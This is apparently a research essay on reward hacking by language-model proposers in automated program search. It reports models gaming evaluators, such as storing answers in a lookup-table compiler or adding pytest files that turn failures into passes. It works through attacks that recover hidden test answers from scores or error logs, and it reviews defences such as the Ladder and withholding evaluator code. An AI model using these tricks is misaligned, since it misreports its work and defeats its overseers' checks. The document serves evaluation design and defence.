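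The main experiments better test whether o1 is inclined to exploit a flaw. It had the private tests for real tasks in its prompt and some reason to exploit them, but apparently did not. It could have told the agent to store the answers, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and edits. The improvements also carried over to other tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, a separate benchmark in several programming languages, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. But the prompt had asked for general improvements and ruled out changes specific to one task, and a stored answer to one task would have added little to an average over dozens.

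### Familiar tricks, fitted to the evaluator

Many exploits that look inventive belong to a few known types. Wang and colleagues sorted all the past incidents they reviewed into eight categories, such as leaving the answers where the agent can read them, running the agent and the evaluator in the same environment, and trusting output that the agent can alter. o3's exploits fit these categories well. Software testers routinely replace functions, and objects that compare as equal to everything also appeared in *ImpossibleBench*, so a model doesn't need to work out such tricks from first principles.

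In one of METR's tasks, an agent had to write software to help a model solve programming-contest problems. In many runs, the agent wrongly assumed that the harness had supplied the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because it suspected that training had instilled the behaviour, though it acknowledged that the label was debatable. The attempts don't meet the definition of targeting, because nothing in this evaluator had led the agent to the supposed flaw.

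In the repaired Rust function, by contrast, the general idea may have been a habit, but the name and output format came from the evaluator. This combination is probably common. A model learns tricks in training, and reading the code lets it see which one will work and how to adapt it. A proposer can therefore target a flaw with very little original reasoning, so its use of a familiar trick is not in itself evidence that it exploited the flaw by accident.

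It can be hard to tell whether a model broke a rule on purpose. METR left one task out of its count because the instructions allowed only a few PyTorch operations and models often used forbidden ones. The evaluator was bad at catching these violations, so they often earned very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break the rule for a better score or had lost track of it.

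### How much inclination varies

Models with access to similar flaws differ widely in how often they use them. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents reward-hacked in 25 scenarios, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, gives the following rates.

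| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times, because a single exploit in 25 runs would already be 4 percent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, although it also develops safety tests with Nvidia, whose models were among those that did badly.

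Differences in ability are unlikely to explain this order. GPT-6.2 Astra could probably find any flaw that Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, can find. In Vesper, by contrast, it was the stronger model that produced the exploits. A more capable model can find more flaws, but whether it uses them depends on how its developer trained it and on the task.

Rates from such tests don't transfer directly to a program search, where the flaws, the prompts and the rewards for honest work are different. Even a low rate can matter in a search because it involves so many attempts. If each candidate had an independent 0.8 percent chance of containing an exploit, a search with 100 candidates would have about a 55 percent chance of producing at least one, and a search with 1,500 would almost certainly produce one. Selection could then spread the exploit through the archive. The UK institute's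 figures for cybersecurity tasks are higher. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

Much of the inclination to exploit evaluators seems to come from training. The models METR tested received no reward for a high score on its tasks, so METR infers that they had learned to exploit evaluators earlier, when scores did determine their reward. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic found in August 2026 research that models that learn to cheat during training go on to develop more serious misbehaviour. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says the company has also deliberately created a version of Claude that seeks reward. Researchers could put this version and the ordinary one in the same search and compare how often each uses the same flaw, which could help separate ability from inclination.

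Developers can also train a model not to exploit evaluators, but a lower measured rate of exploits may be misleading. METR warns that if a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches an exploit, the model may learn exploits that the monitor misses. It may also learn to leave the plan out of its written reasoning. o3 was easy to study because it described what it was doing. A later proposer might target the same flaw without mentioning it, and researchers would see only a tidy program with a high score.

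## Do hidden tests hold up when the search keeps receiving scores?

Hidden tests hold up well if researchers run them only once, on the program that wins the search. Feeding every candidate's hidden score back into the search makes them less reliable, because each score reveals a little about the hidden cases. Hidden tests are appealing because researchers don't need to know what the proposer intended. A program that stores the answers to the visible tests will fail new ones, even if its code looks tidy.

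Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows participants the test inputs but withholds the answers (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*). Some of the answers determine the scores on a public leaderboard, which participants see throughout the competition, and the rest determine the final ranking. In a contest on predicting photo quality, Kaggle used 3,600 items for the leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. A program search can divide its hidden cases in the same way, into a steering set whose scores help decide which programs become parents and a final set that stays unused until the search ends.

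A final set gives an unbiased estimate only the first time it is used. With 1,000 yes/no cases, a program's score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If researchers run the 20 best programs on the set and report the highest score, luck adds about 3 points when the programs are equally good and their errors are independent. If they change the prompt and search again because of a poor result, the final set has begun to influence the search.

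### Learning the answers from scores

Blum and Hardt show that someone with no skill at the task can use the scores from a steering set to beat chance on that set. Suppose the set has *n* yes/no items, and an attacker submits *k* answer sheets filled in at random. By luck, about half of the sheets score above 50 percent. The attacker keeps those, takes a majority vote on each item, and submits the result. Its score exceeds 50 percent by an amount that grows like √(*k*/*n*).

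A small change to this attack makes use of the other sheets too. If a sheet scores 48 percent, reversing all its answers gives one that scores 52 percent. A random sheet's score is on average about 0.4/√*n* away from one half, so after the reversals each sheet is right about a given item with probability ½ + 0.4/√*n*. Among *k* sheets, the number of correct votes on an item averages *k*/2 + 0.4*k*/√*n*, with a standard deviation of about √*k*/2. The majority is therefore right with probability of about

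Φ(0.8√(*k*/*n*)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

For *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 500, this gives an apparent accuracy of about 71 percent. The attacker's expected accuracy on new items is still 50 percent, because it can only guess at them. Submitting the best of the 500 random sheets would yield only about 55 percent, so most of the gain comes from combining the sheets. The table shows the apparent accuracy for other sizes.

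| Hidden items | 100 sheets | 500 sheets | 1,500 sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 71% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 57% | 62% |

With exact scores, an attacker can also reverse one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which reveals all 1,000 answers after 1,001 submissions. Rounding the scores prevents this, because a single answer changes the score by only 0.1 points. Rounding does much less against the majority attack. Blum and Hardt prove that this attack still works when each reported score is off by up to 1/√*n*, or about 3 points for 1,000 items.

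### Releasing less information

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score, so the attacker can't tell a submission that scored 49 percent from one that scored 51. Out of 500 random submissions, only about seven on average score higher than every one before them, and the margin reduces that number further. In an experiment with 4,000 hidden labels, Kaggle's scoring method gave the attacker a strongly inflated score. The Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from luck, even though Blum and Hardt had adapted the attack to use only the submissions that set a record.

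Their proof bounds how much the attacker can learn. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of η the best score can improve only about 1/η times. A list of the submissions that improved it, together with their scores, contains everything the attacker learned. Because this list is short, relatively few different final submissions are possible, and it is unlikely that any of them fits the hidden answers well by luck. The error grows at most like (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), so extra submissions increase it far less than under Kaggle's method.

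This guarantee is useful only with a lot of hidden data. For 1,000 items and 500 submissions, the best choice of margin still allows an error of up to about 34 percentage points, more than the 21 points the majority attack gains with no protection. With a million items, the limit is about 3.5 points. These are worst-case limits, and the Ladder did much better in the experiment. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. By the same reasoning, a harness that reported a separate best score to each of OpenEvolve's five islands would need about five times as many hidden cases.

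The Ladder also gives an evolutionary program search too little information, because the search has to rank candidates that are not the best so far and the Ladder gives all of them the same score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that avoids this problem by letting the analyst work freely with visible data and using the hidden data only to detect overfitting. Thresholdout compares a model's average score on the two sets. If the averages differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the visible average, which the analyst could already calculate. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden average with some noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

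Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data with nothing to learn. Each set had 10,000 examples with 10,000 attributes per example, and labels were chosen by coin flip. The simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63 percent on an ordinary hidden set, although its true accuracy was 50 percent. Thresholdout returned an accuracy within its tolerance of 4 points. The experiment used less strict settings for Thresholdout than the proof requires.

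A second algorithm, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers and limits how many of them can be warnings. Suppose a search with 1,500 candidates chooses parents by their visible scores, receives a warning when a candidate does much worse on the hidden set, and stops after the third warning. About 560 million sequences of replies are possible. With 1,000 hidden yes/no cases, a program chosen without any hidden feedback has at most about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of scoring 12 points above its true rate. Multiplying that chance by the number of sequences gives an upper limit of about 1 in 6,000 for the search's final program. Hidden tests therefore stay reliable much longer when they only trigger warnings than when the search optimizes for their scores.

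An evaluator that can generate new cases doesn't have to reuse hidden ones. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks that create new questions for every test. A search for noise filters could likewise generate new random signals for each test. But a candidate can then win because it drew easy cases, so the harness should score the leading programs again on the same new set of cases.

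### Where program search differs from the model

The attack is harder for a proposer than for Blum and Hardt's attacker, who can see the test inputs and fill in any answer. The proposer has to submit a program, and can't write down answers to inputs it has never seen. The attack would still work if the proposer wrote programs that turn each input into an arbitrary but repeatable answer, then combined hundreds of them by majority vote. But a proposer trying to solve the task has no reason to write such a program, and anyone who read the code would notice.

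A more ordinary leak occurs through a program's constants. Many candidates contain a random seed, threshold or weight that barely affects the program's real quality but slightly shifts its score on any particular set of cases. If a new seed typically changes the hidden score by a point, the best of 1,500 seeds will score more than 3 points above average by luck alone. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes this type of problem as the program-writing version of an analyst reusing hidden data, with the search in place of the analyst. It reports that leading language models fit their programs to the test configurations even when the prompt does not encourage cheating.

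Reusing hidden data has often done less harm in practice than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the 1,785 submissions to the photo contest. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested one explanation, that successful strategies have short descriptions. One AI agent searched for good machine-learning models with repeated access to a validation set. A fresh agent then tried to match the result using only the training data and an extremely short prompt. In another test, the searching agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far. The results supported the explanation. When Bertran and colleagues deliberately caused overfitting, short prompts no longer reproduced the scores, because a few words can describe a good method but not the answers to hundreds of cases.

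A program that passes this test probably hasn't memorised the hidden cases, but it may still exploit a flaw, because many exploits also have short descriptions. For example, a fresh agent could reproduce CacheCraft's exploit from the description "Keep every token".

*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports four runs that evolved agents for data-science and literature-search tasks. The score on held-out cases rose at every point the researchers checked, and in one run it went from 69 to 86 percent on 900 data-science problems. The paper takes this as a sign that the runs did not overfit, since overfitting should eventually make held-out scores fall. But the score on the cases that steer the search can rise faster than the held-out score, so a rising held-out score doesn't show that the steering score was accurate.

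### Logs that print the answers

Error logs can reveal hidden cases much faster than scores do. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a reward-hacking benchmark with a typical test script. When a program fails a case, the script stops and prints the input, the program's output and the expected output. This is harmless there because the script runs only visible tests.

Suppose instead that a harness ran 1,000 hidden yes/no items through such a script and put the log in the next prompt. A program that guesses gets about half right. Each run reveals one wrong answer, and the next candidate can store the correction. After about 500 candidates, the program scores 100 percent, compared with 71 percent for the majority attack. In one version of the benchmark, the script prints three failures before it stops, which would cut the number of candidates needed to about 170.

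A candidate also receives every hidden input when it runs. If the harness forwards whatever the candidate prints, it can copy those inputs into the next prompt. Two proposers in *AgenticEvolve* built a similar channel from error messages but didn't use it for hidden test data. A harness can close both leaks by providing detailed logs only for visible cases.

### Exploits that spread through the archive

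One candidate may contain an exploit by chance, but later candidates can copy it from the archived programs in their prompts. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of copying between coding agents.

Hu and colleagues first trained small open models with a flawed evaluator until the models learned to cheat it. One model mostly ended the test run early with a code that signals success. Another mostly added a configuration file that makes the testing tool, pytest, report failures as passes. They then showed these models' programs to models without this training, presented as a teammate's examples from different tasks. A new program counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed evaluator and failed a stricter one.

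The table shows results for five of the 14 models when the examples came from the model that favoured the configuration file. The last column covers only tasks where the model failed on its first attempt and then received the error report.

| Model | Hacks on first attempt, 3 examples | Hacks on first attempt, 10 examples | Hacks after an error report, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
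| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick at first, but often did once its own attempt had failed. Some figures in the last column vary a lot between repeated experiments, partly because few first attempts failed. Still, a model's first reply to an example is a poor guide to what it will do after several rounds of feedback.

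Agents kept copying hacks after the agent that introduced them had left. Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent saw only passing programs from the agent before it. On hard tasks, hacks persisted in several chains. In one of them, the hack became more common, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

To estimate when hacks will spread, suppose a small fraction *x* of the passing programs are hacks and each agent sees *k* passing programs. An agent sees a hack with probability about *kx* and then copies it successfully with probability θ. If an agent that sees no hack passes the evaluator with probability *u*, hacks make up about *kxθ*/*u* of the next round's passing programs. Hacks therefore spread when *R* = *kθ*/*u* is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. With five examples and a 10 percent chance of copying a hack successfully, *R* is 0.6 if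 agents that see no hack solve 80 percent of tasks, but 2 if they solve only 25 percent. Hacks spread more easily on hard tasks because agents produce fewer genuine solutions, so hacks make up a larger share of the passing programs.

The calculation assumes that the agents draw examples at random from the passing programs, so it probably understates the danger in an evolutionary archive. An exploit there often scores higher than any genuine program, which makes the harness more likely to select it. The proposer also edits its parent's code, so a child keeps the exploit unless an edit happens to remove it. On the other hand, all the candidates in a search work on the same task, so the proposer may be less likely to copy an exploit if the archive contains a good genuine solution. When Hu and colleagues asked an agent to combine four submissions, the final program was almost never a hack if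 one of the models without the training had also passed.

An exploit is harder to remove once it has spread through the archive. Deleting the program that first used it isn't enough, because the exploit may remain in that program's descendants and in unrelated programs whose prompts included that program as an example. Hu and colleagues found that a separate reviewer model blocked most hacks, although even the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when their prompt showed that the program had passed the flawed evaluator, so a harness should leave the score out of that prompt.

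### What held-out tests catch

*ImpossibleBench* found that hiding the tests almost eliminated exploits, but most of the exploits it recorded needed an answer that only the tests contained. In a broader comparison, *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and held back 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests. The researchers then compared the held-out test results with a language model's judgments of the finished programs.

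On the 145 problems whose tests accepted every valid solution, nine programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Two were clear reward hacks, and three were heuristics that exploited patterns in the tests. The other four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, so flagging them was a false alarm. Each of these four failed only one case, so requiring two failures would have removed all the false alarms, but it might also have missed some of the other five programs.

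The held-out tests also failed to flag some programs. One agent cheated by changing the test file, yet its program also passed the held-out cases. Three programs by Claude Code passed every test with a heuristic that worked only because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. The held-out cases were drawn at random from the same collection, so they had the same bias.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little to a model judge, which they found highly effective in clear cases. However, people reviewed only 27 programs, nearly all flagged by a judge or another automatic check, and the researchers assumed the rest were legitimate. If the judges and the tests missed the same hack, nobody would have counted it. The study also includes very few clear hacks, and none of the agents worked in an evolutionary search.

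Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did test agents within search loops. Their 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For example, the visible tests for a database check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test asks for both in one query. The held-out scores never return to the search. The paper's measure of reward hacking is the gap

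Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The clearest exploit came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex agent computed the correct output for each visible test program with an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search picked the table because its visible score was higher, a choice that a final test set would have exposed immediately.

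Most large gaps had less suspicious causes. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, because the agent had written each feature separately and the parts did not work together. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, so Δ mostly measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also suggests that many failures came from a lack of skill.

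Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. In the same team's *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the visible score improved without any improvement in the hidden score on 26 percent of GPU-kernel tasks after 10 steps and 58 percent after 100. In SpecBench, adding harder visible tests narrowed the gap for one database task from 35 to 9 points but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler.

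### New cases don't add a missing check

A program's score on hidden cases estimates how it would score on all possible cases of the same kind, under the same scoring rule. If the rule has a flaw, a program that exploits it will score well on new cases too. For example, CacheCraft has no length check, so a policy that keeps every token does well on any prompt. Its visible and hidden scores would be almost equal, and Δ would be close to zero. Adding more hidden prompts would measure the inflated score more precisely but would not reveal the flaw.

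Zhao and colleagues found a similar blind spot in a much larger program, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers tested it on a standard collection of over 900 C programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. In nearly all the additional failures, the compiler accepted code it should have rejected, such as a line that stores the word "hello" in a variable meant for numbers.

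The standard collection contains only valid programs, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. The compiler passed more than 97 percent of the held-out tests that used valid programs combining several features. SpecBench exposed the problem because someone had thought to check whether the compiler rejected invalid code, and had written 61 of the 299 held-out tests for that requirement.

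Changing how the evaluator runs a program can also expose exploits that new inputs would miss. Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator used the same test inputs as the flawed one, but it called each program's function directly, without pytest, and compared the returned value with the expected answer as text. The configuration file that turned failures into passes therefore had no effect. If they had kept pytest and only replaced the inputs, the file would have worked just as well on the hidden tests.

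## What is gained and lost by withholding the evaluator from the proposer?

Withholding the evaluator's source code from the proposer prevents exploits that the proposer could write only after reading it. The proposer can still exploit flaws by accident or with familiar tricks. How much worse the search performs depends on what else the designer withholds. Withholding the scoring code probably makes little difference, but the search can do much worse if the proposer no longer learns why programs fail.

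Google Cloud tells AlphaEvolve users to put the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see. This is the last of five precautions it lists, and it gives no evidence of how well any of them works. Two of the others are tests of the candidate program. The evaluator should run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs, and it should flag any program that finishes within microseconds, since it may be returning stored answers. Such tests catch only the tricks that someone thought of in advance. Withholding the source also gives some protection against flaws nobody has noticed, and the user only has to add one file.

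The same guide recommends fixed random seeds, so that a program always receives the same score. Fixed seeds make withholding the evaluator more important, because a proposer that can read the seed can generate the test cases. In Ai and colleagues' experiment with noisy signals, one program had settings tuned to the grader's seeds.

### Exploits that need the source and exploits that don't

A proposer that can't see the evaluator's source will struggle to write an exploit that depends on an arbitrary detail, such as the name of a scoring function or the wrong answer that one test expects. Hiding the source helps much less if the exploit is a familiar technique. At the invented rates used earlier, hiding it reduces the share of candidates with the exploit from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400, but a search with 1,500 candidates still has a 98 percent chance of producing at least one.

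Withholding the evaluator does not prevent accidents, such as the slice that CacheCraft's proposer dropped, or tricks that a model knows from training. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine reached a perfect score even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from it.

A proposer can also work out some details from feedback, since even bare scores reveal information about hidden cases. Suppose a circle-packing evaluator accepts overlaps up to a secret tolerance between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻². The proposer submits packings with overlaps of known size and learns only whether each one passes. Each reply can halve the range of possible exponents, so about six candidates are enough to find the tolerance to within a factor of two. A designer gains little by keeping such a number secret and may as well state it in the task description.

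### What honest search loses

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse a search does when the proposer receives only scores and earlier code. The candidates are programs that wrap a language model and control what it stores, looks up and sees at each step. The proposer, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, can normally read the code, scores and execution traces of every earlier candidate. A trace records the prompts, the wrapped model's outputs and the changes to the program's memory.

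In this comparison, the wrapped model had to solve classification problems, such as predicting the criminal charge from a case description. All three versions of the search showed the proposer the earlier candidates' scores and code. The last column gives the number of runs that beat the same model working without examples.

| What else the proposer received | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Runs above the baseline |
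|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Summaries written by a language model | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Raw execution traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

When the proposer could read traces, its median candidate beat the best one it produced without them. Summaries did not make up for the missing traces, perhaps because they left out details the proposer needed to diagnose a failure.

These accuracies come from the examples that guided the search, so they may include some overfitting. The program that Lee and colleagues selected from the full version still scored 48.6 percent on separate test examples, compared with 40.9 percent for the best hand-designed alternative. The counts in the last column suggest that each version had a single search of 40 candidates, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The three versions differed only in what they revealed about the candidates, so none of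 the 15-point gain came from showing the proposer more of the scoring code.

The proposer's notes from another search show how it used the traces. That search improved an agent that solves tasks in a computer terminal. The first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt about cleaning up, and the success rate fell from 64.4 percent to 58.9 and 57.8. The proposer concluded that the new prompt was making the agent delete things it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the fixes, and got 63.3 percent. Repairing faults found in the traces did not always raise the score above the starting point. The first six candidates all scored below it, including some that made such repairs. The seventh, which gave the agent a description of its computer before it started work, scored highest in the search.

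*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that evolves prompts. After each trial, a feedback function returns a score and a short text, and a language model uses both to rewrite the prompt. When the task is to answer questions from several documents, the text lists the documents the system has yet to find. For instruction-following tasks, it lists which constraints the answer met and which it missed.

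On an eight-billion-parameter model, GEPA raised the average over six benchmarks by 9.6 points. Reinforcement learning from scores alone raised it by 3.7 points and used 24,000 trials per benchmark, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. But the methods differ in much more than feedback, since reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the same kind of written feedback to two other prompt optimizers on a different model, the two gained 3.3 and 6.1 points, while GEPA gained 12.2. Much of GEPA's advantage must therefore come from how it uses the feedback.

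A cleaner test keeps the same method but removes the written feedback. In *Object Aligner*, Drchal (2026) did this with GEPA on tasks that involve turning text into structured records. The scoring program compares each record with the correct one and can list the corrections that would gain the most points. Drchal ran each search ten times with these corrections and ten times with the score alone. *optimize_anything* (2026) reports similar comparisons for a system that improves code and other text. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) used GEPA to evolve prompts for removing personal information from texts while keeping the texts useful.

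| Task | Source | Score only | With detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation charts with coded values | Drchal | 0.622 | 0.963 |
| Entities and relations in scientific texts | Drchal | 0.283 | 0.451 |
| Sorting items by a stated key | Drchal | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| Circle packing, share of the best result | *optimize_anything* | 94% | 100% |
| Prompts for analyzing facility requests | *optimize_anything* | 82.5 | 86.3 |
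| Anonymizing texts, one of the datasets | *Adaptive Text Anonymization* | About 0.69 | About 0.56 |

Feedback helped most when the correct output followed an arbitrary convention. In the coded charts, opaque codes replaced readable values, and the proposer couldn't learn what each code meant from a single score. Feedback added almost nothing on sorting, because the score alone was enough to guide the search. The corrections produced the large gain on the charts by teaching the proposer what output the evaluator accepts, so similar messages could also reveal what the evaluator fails to check.

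However, written feedback can point towards the intended task when the score does not. In one of Drchal's biomedical tasks, a simple score ignored whether the links between items were correct, but the corrections mentioned wrong links. On a stricter score that counted the links, prompts from the search with corrections scored 0.442 and those from the search without them scored 0.280, so the proposer used the information even though selection did not reward it.

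The anonymization result shows that more feedback isn't always better. A search that used detailed feedback throughout improved the prompts slowly and ran out of trials before it caught up. A search that began with simple scores and then switched to detailed feedback did best, at about 0.74.

Withholding explanations may also make a search overfit. *EnactOpt* (2026) evolves the software around agents that act in physical or simulated environments. When the proposer saw only the task descriptions and final outcomes, success rose by 3.75 points under familiar conditions but fell by 1.91 points under changed ones. When the proposer had a diagnosis of the agent's decisions, success rose under both. In Ai and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, showing the proposer the evaluator's source raised scores on the evaluator's own signals but hardly at all on different ones. The two experiments involve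 very different tasks, but they suggest that telling a proposer why a program failed helps its programs generalize more than showing it how the evaluator calculates the score.

### Explaining failures without showing the code

A designer can withhold the scoring code but still give the proposer a full specification and a reason for each failure. For circle packing, the specification would include every rule, including the tolerance, and a failure message might say that circles 3 and 17 overlap by 0.02. The proposer would not see the function that tests for overlap, so it couldn't search that function for a missing case.

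The messages can be short. Drchal varied the number of corrections from none to all of them, and also tried showing the complete correct answer. On the scientific texts, one correction brought most of the improvement. On most tasks, five corrections did nearly as well as the full answer. Harder tasks, such as the coded charts, needed five to ten corrections for most of the gain.

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests nearly eliminated exploits but also reduced the number of tasks that models solved honestly. Tests often settle details that a written specification leaves open, such as the exact format of an answer, so a designer who hides the evaluator's code should add all such details to the specification.

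The evaluator should also describe errors in terms of the task's rules. A raw Python error report usually lists the files involved and quotes the line that failed in each, so an error inside the evaluator can put fragments of its source into the next prompt. *AgenticEvolve*'s reports revealed the location of the evaluator's file in this way. A message such as "the function must return 26 pairs of coordinates" is more useful to a proposer that is solving the task as intended, and it reveals less about the evaluator.

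Detailed messages about particular test cases can also lead the proposer to store facts about those cases in the prompt it writes. GEPA's standard instructions ask the model to record "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" in the new prompt. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on tasks in a computer terminal, and the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and 195 after the second. The additions were lessons named after individual tasks, some apparently with details copied from them, and the prompt from the first set transferred badly to later tasks. Nothing suggests the model was trying to cheat, since it was following its instructions to record facts and the detailed feedback supplied them. A better message would name the broken rule without giving the answer.

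It is still uncertain how many exploits this compromise would prevent. Lee et al. and Drchal measured accuracy, not exploits, and Ai et al. varied access to the source but not the quality of the explanations. An experiment that varied both would show whether good explanations bring back some of the exploits.

### The objection from cryptography

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. His principle now guides security engineering in general. People can replace a stolen key quickly, but if a system depends on a secret design, one leak makes it insecure, and a new design takes far longer to produce.

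An evaluator's hidden test cases, or the random seeds that generate them, work like a cipher's key. If they leak, the designer can draw new ones, and programs that stored the old answers will fail. The scoring rule is like the cipher's design, and new test cases won't help if the rule lacks a necessary check. Google's advice therefore relies on keeping the design secret, which Kerckhoffs warned against. That secrecy can fail because a model may know a public evaluator from its training, and a user can accidentally expose a private one, for example by choosing the AlphaEvolve setting that adds the fixed code to the prompt.

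Withholding the evaluator also prevents the proposer from reporting flaws it might have noticed in the scoring code. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench*, for example, instructed models to report flawed tests. A designer can still get such reports by asking a separate model to review the code before the search.

The usual reply is that secrecy can still delay an exploit, as one of several protections. In the example with the familiar technique, withholding the source raises the average wait for the first exploit from 20 candidates to 400, but a search with 1,500 candidates still has a 98 percent chance of producing one. An output check that stops 95 percent of exploits would, on its own, also lower the rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400 and leave the same 98 percent chance. If the designer uses both protections and they work independently, the rate falls to 1 in 8,000 and the chance to about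 17 percent.

Real protections are less independent than this. A check usually stops some kinds of exploit every time and never stops others, and those it misses may include tricks a proposer knows without reading any code. The delay also shrinks over time, because repeated searches against the same evaluator produce more feedback and newer models guess better.

Designers can apply Kerckhoffs's principle by testing the evaluator against agents that can read its code, and still withhold the code during the search. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) did this in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Before accepting a task, they told agents to score as highly as possible without doing the engineering, and in some of these trials they also gave the agents the scoring code. In the real trials, models could neither read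 nor query the scorer. If an evaluator withstands attacks from agents that can read it, a later leak of its code does much less damage.

### What agents do when they can't see the scorer

Hiding the scorer might just lead an agent to search for it or to target whatever it can still see. Cole and colleagues looked for both behaviors. Fourteen models attempted each OWE-Bench task eight times, with 4 to 18 hours per attempt. Language models reviewed all 2,912 trials, and people checked every exploit attempt included in the final count of 38, or 1.3 percent of trials. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3 percent, or about 11 of its 208 trials. The other thirteen models had a combined rate of about 1 percent.

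No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the scorer ran separately from the agent's workspace and used its own clean copy of the checking code. Attempts to recover hidden answers also failed, including GPT-6.1 Sol's attempt to find the private random seeds by brute force. Eight attempts of other kinds earned points before Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

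The low rate is encouraging, but withholding may not be the cause. There was no matching set of ordinary trials with a visible scorer. The tested models are also newer than o3, which METR often caught exploiting visible scoring code, and their developers may have trained them differently. The benchmark's construction helped too, since its 26 tasks were chosen from about 400 that passed automated checks, and reviewers tested them for exploits. Finally, the reviewing models may have missed some attempts, and people checked only the attempts that those models flagged.

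Some of the effort went into fitting the visible test cases. For the MicroPython task, Argon wrote shortcuts for functions that appeared in the public tests, and the shortcuts failed the hidden checks. In a design task, some programs returned stored copies of the public models and scored barely above the starting solution. Many programs not counted as exploits also overfitted the visible cases. On average, programs scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, and Argon's scored 35 points higher.

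The agents were poor at judging this difference. When Cole and colleagues gave finished runs one more hour and told the agents to validate every change on the visible cases, the hidden scores were no better than with a neutral instruction. Choosing the best of eight attempts by visible score gained 6.4 points over a random choice, but choosing by hidden score would have gained about twice as much. Complete secrecy therefore makes a search less able to recognise its best programs.

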